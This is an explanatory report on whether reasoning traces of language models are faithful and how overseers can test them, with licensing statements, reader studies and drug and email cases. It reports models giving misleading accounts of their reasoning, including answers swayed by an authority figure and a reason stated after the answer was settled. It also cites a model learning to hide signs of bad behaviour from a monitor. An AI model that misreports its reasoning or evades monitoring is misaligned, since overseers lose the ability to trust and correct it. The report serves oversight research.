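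It also left open whether the traces were faithful. Seven attempts failed to find a compact place in the model where the professor's opinion took effect. In the selected cases, 73% of the traces mentioned the professor, but a trace can do that without correctly describing how the opinion affected the answer.

To keep such claims apart, Li and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *licensing statement* with every claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning. It has three parts:

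1. The property claimed, with its definition and scope.
2. The material examined, which could be internal activity, the raw trace, a summary of it, or an explanation written for users.
3. The links between the evidence and the claim. The researchers mark each link as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed.

The evidence justifies a conclusion if it supports every link the conclusion needs. If some links are assumed and the rest are supported, the conclusion is justified only if the assumptions hold. If any link is unsupported, the evidence does not justify the conclusion.

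Their example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to misleading claims of authority. Applied to the professor study, the statement looks like this:

| Link | Status | What the university may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Unsupported | It should not show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer |
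| From the trace to the answer | Assumed | It may treat the answer as based on the stated reasoning only on condition that a later test supports this |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor | Supported | It may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested |

The last permission is limited because the monitor had the answer key, so the test covers only questions whose answers the university already knows.

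None of the four properties covers whether the answer is correct. An overseer deciding whether to believe that B is safer also needs a link from the model's answer to the facts about the drugs, which a record or an independent check could support. Li and colleagues allow people to add properties, and correctness would be a sensible one to add. A statement for the other-route version could then mark the link from computation to trace as unsupported and the link from answer to facts as supported.

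### What readers get from a trace

Overseers may think that they can read a trace critically without being misled. Studies of readers give them little reason for confidence.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They removed earlier sentences one at a time and recorded whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a chosen point. For each point, eighty people with degrees saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one whose removal changed what the model wrote. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

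In one example, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. An earlier sentence restating the problem gave this distance and was among the candidates for what influenced the model, but the influential sentence was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The test measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, and the problems were easy for the models. So readers may be better than this at finding the steps that matter most to an answer, but they shouldn't assume they can find them by reading.

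In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth also describe readers who abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

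Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the overseer's problem of whether to accept an answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong. The table shows the results for each kind of explanation. The figures for wrong answers are derived from the study's reported accuracy rates.

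| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support a little more favorable view of traces, since people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, so all these differences are rough.

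The arguments for and against did as well overall, and people who read them accepted fewer wrong answers. A different model wrote these arguments after R1 had answered, so they weren't meant to describe how R1 reached its answer. An overseer who no longer trusts a trace can ask another model for the same kind of arguments. They are most useful when accepting a wrong answer would be worse than rejecting a right one.

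Readers also often fail to notice when reasoning skips a step. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's reasoning about a moral situation. Most of the texts contained planted errors. People reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the texts that had none.

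People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more and report fewer errors. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Moral questions may be an especially hard test because readers can't look up the right answer. But an undisclosed influence is probably harder to notice than a skipped step, since an argument can be complete without mentioning the influence.

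### A procedure for the overseer

These findings, together with the earlier ones about grounds and accuracy, suggest a procedure.

To identify the kind of failure, the overseer should first ask whether the finding concerns this trace or the model in general, and which test produced it. If someone suspects that part of the prompt influenced the answer, the easiest test is to delete that part and ask again. If nobody can establish what produced the answer, the overseer should treat its origin as unknown, as in the early-answer version of the drug case.

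**2. The overseer should ask what their belief rested on.** They may have relied on the argument itself, the trace as a report that the model used a good method, the model's track record, or a general impression of competence. People can misjudge this, so it helps to write down their confidence in the answer before reading the trace. If it rises a lot afterwards, much of their confidence came from the trace.

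Overseers should look for evidence for the conclusion that doesn't depend on the stated reasoning, such as the model's record on similar questions, a published source, or an analysis by someone who hasn't seen the model's answer. Another run of the same model is not enough.

**4. Overseers should test the stated reason by changing the factor it names.** If the trace gives serious side effects as the reason, the overseer can change the side-effect numbers in the data and see whether the answer changes. The answer may depend on side effects even if the model never relied on the written step, and editing the data tests for this while editing the trace does not. The overseer should also change details that should not matter, such as the names of the drugs.

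**5. Set the required confidence by the cost of error.** Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of a check that would catch the mistake. The check is worth making if

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*.

The overseer can therefore skip it only if *p* is at least 1 − *C* ÷ *L*.

The fourth step can expose a false reason that looks fine in a single answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a vehicle that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices would have killed the men, so the stated principle can't be the whole reason. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more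 generally for judging models on groups of related prompts, since an answer swayed by the user's opinion can look coherent by itself.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so the overseer should run each version of the test several times. The altered data should also remain believable. Artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense, so Mayne and colleagues compared real records that differed in one or two features.

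### A misrouted email

Suppose an online shop uses a model to send customers' emails to the right department. For one email, the model writes that the customer is asking about a missing parcel and chooses "delivery". The manager replaces the reasoning with dots, and the model still chooses "delivery". (All the values in this case and the next are invented, apart from those carried over from the drug trial.)

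The steps did not affect the answer, at least in this test, which is unsurprising for such an easy task. The manager had never read the traces and had relied on the lack of complaints from staff. For better evidence, the manager checks 100 old emails and finds that the model sent 94 to the right place. When the manager edits the email to report an app that won't open instead of a missing parcel, the model correctly chooses "technical support".

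A misrouted email wastes ten minutes of staff time, and checking one takes a minute. The required confidence is therefore 1 − 1 ÷ 10, or 90%, and the manager can let the model continue without checks. The record might slightly overstate the model's accuracy, but that hardly matters, because even if the true accuracy were 88%, skipping the checks would waste a net average of twelve seconds per email.

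### A hospital's choice of drug

Suppose a hospital must choose between drugs A and B for 2,000 patients a year. A model gives a pharmacist four steps of reasoning in favour of B, and the pharmacist then learns that the model had settled on B before writing them. The pharmacist had taken the steps as a report of a careful comparison, and can no longer trust the conclusion on that basis.

The model has answered 27 of 30 earlier questions about drug trials correctly, but 26 of the 30 only required comparing two counts. The other four required weighing different harms against each other, and it got two of those right. So this record supports only part of the answer, that B caused fewer serious side effects.

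The pharmacist then makes altered copies of the trial file and runs the model ten times on each. When the numbers of serious side effects are swapped, so that B has sixty and A thirty, the model answers A every time. That is reassuring, because the answer depends on the result given in the trace. If the model had kept answering B, it might have been relying on something it had read about the drugs elsewhere.

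In another copy, the pharmacist leaves the serious side effects unchanged and raises the number of patients who stopped taking B early from 90 to 300. The model still answers B every time, so it evidently gives early stopping little weight, as step 4 of the trace suggests. But sensible doctors could disagree about how much weight 300 patients stopping early should get, so the test doesn't show that the model is right.

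If A is the safer drug by the same margin, choosing B would cause about 60 extra serious side effects a year. Even with 90% confidence that B is safer, the expected harm is six a year, which easily justifies two days of a statistician's time. The statistician should work from the original file without seeing the model's answer, and the hospital's doctors should decide how much the early stopping matters. If a patient needs one of the drugs before this review is finished, B is still the better choice on the evidence so far. Choosing B for one patient today requires less confidence than ending the search for mistakes.

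### Trust in the answer and trust in the system

The statistician may confirm that B is safer, but the model's account of how it chose B would still be false. The hospital can then trust the answer while trusting the system less.

What else the overseers should distrust depends on what went wrong. If a remark about the head of research swayed the answer, similar remarks in other prompts may have swayed other answers. The hospital should find earlier prompts that revealed what someone wanted to hear and rerun them without those remarks. If the model used a sound method but described a different one, its other answers about drugs may be as reliable as before, but its other descriptions of its methods are more doubtful.

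Overseers should be most suspicious of what the model says about its own conduct, such as a claim that it read the whole trial file and repeated its calculations. A false account of how it chose B is more direct evidence about how well it reports on itself than about how well it knows medicine. The hospital can check a medical claim against other sources, but the model's own report may be the only evidence of its conduct unless someone has kept records. Overseers should therefore rely on logs of which files the model opened and which programs it ran.

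Models' accounts of themselves aren't worthless. Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation helped other models predict the explaining model's answers to related questions:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

The gain is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected. Across 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%. It also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

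However, when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Most of the gain therefore came from what another capable model could have written about the answer, and little came from anything only the model knew about itself. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predicting model to the wrong prediction, so the average gain offers little reassurance to an overseer who has to rely on one report about one important action.

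Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. These measurements would help an overseer decide how much to rely on a system's traces, though they wouldn't show whether a particular answer is right. Rewarding a model for traces that look better can destroy their value as evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that a model trained this way may learn to hide the signs of bad behaviour while continuing to behave badly.
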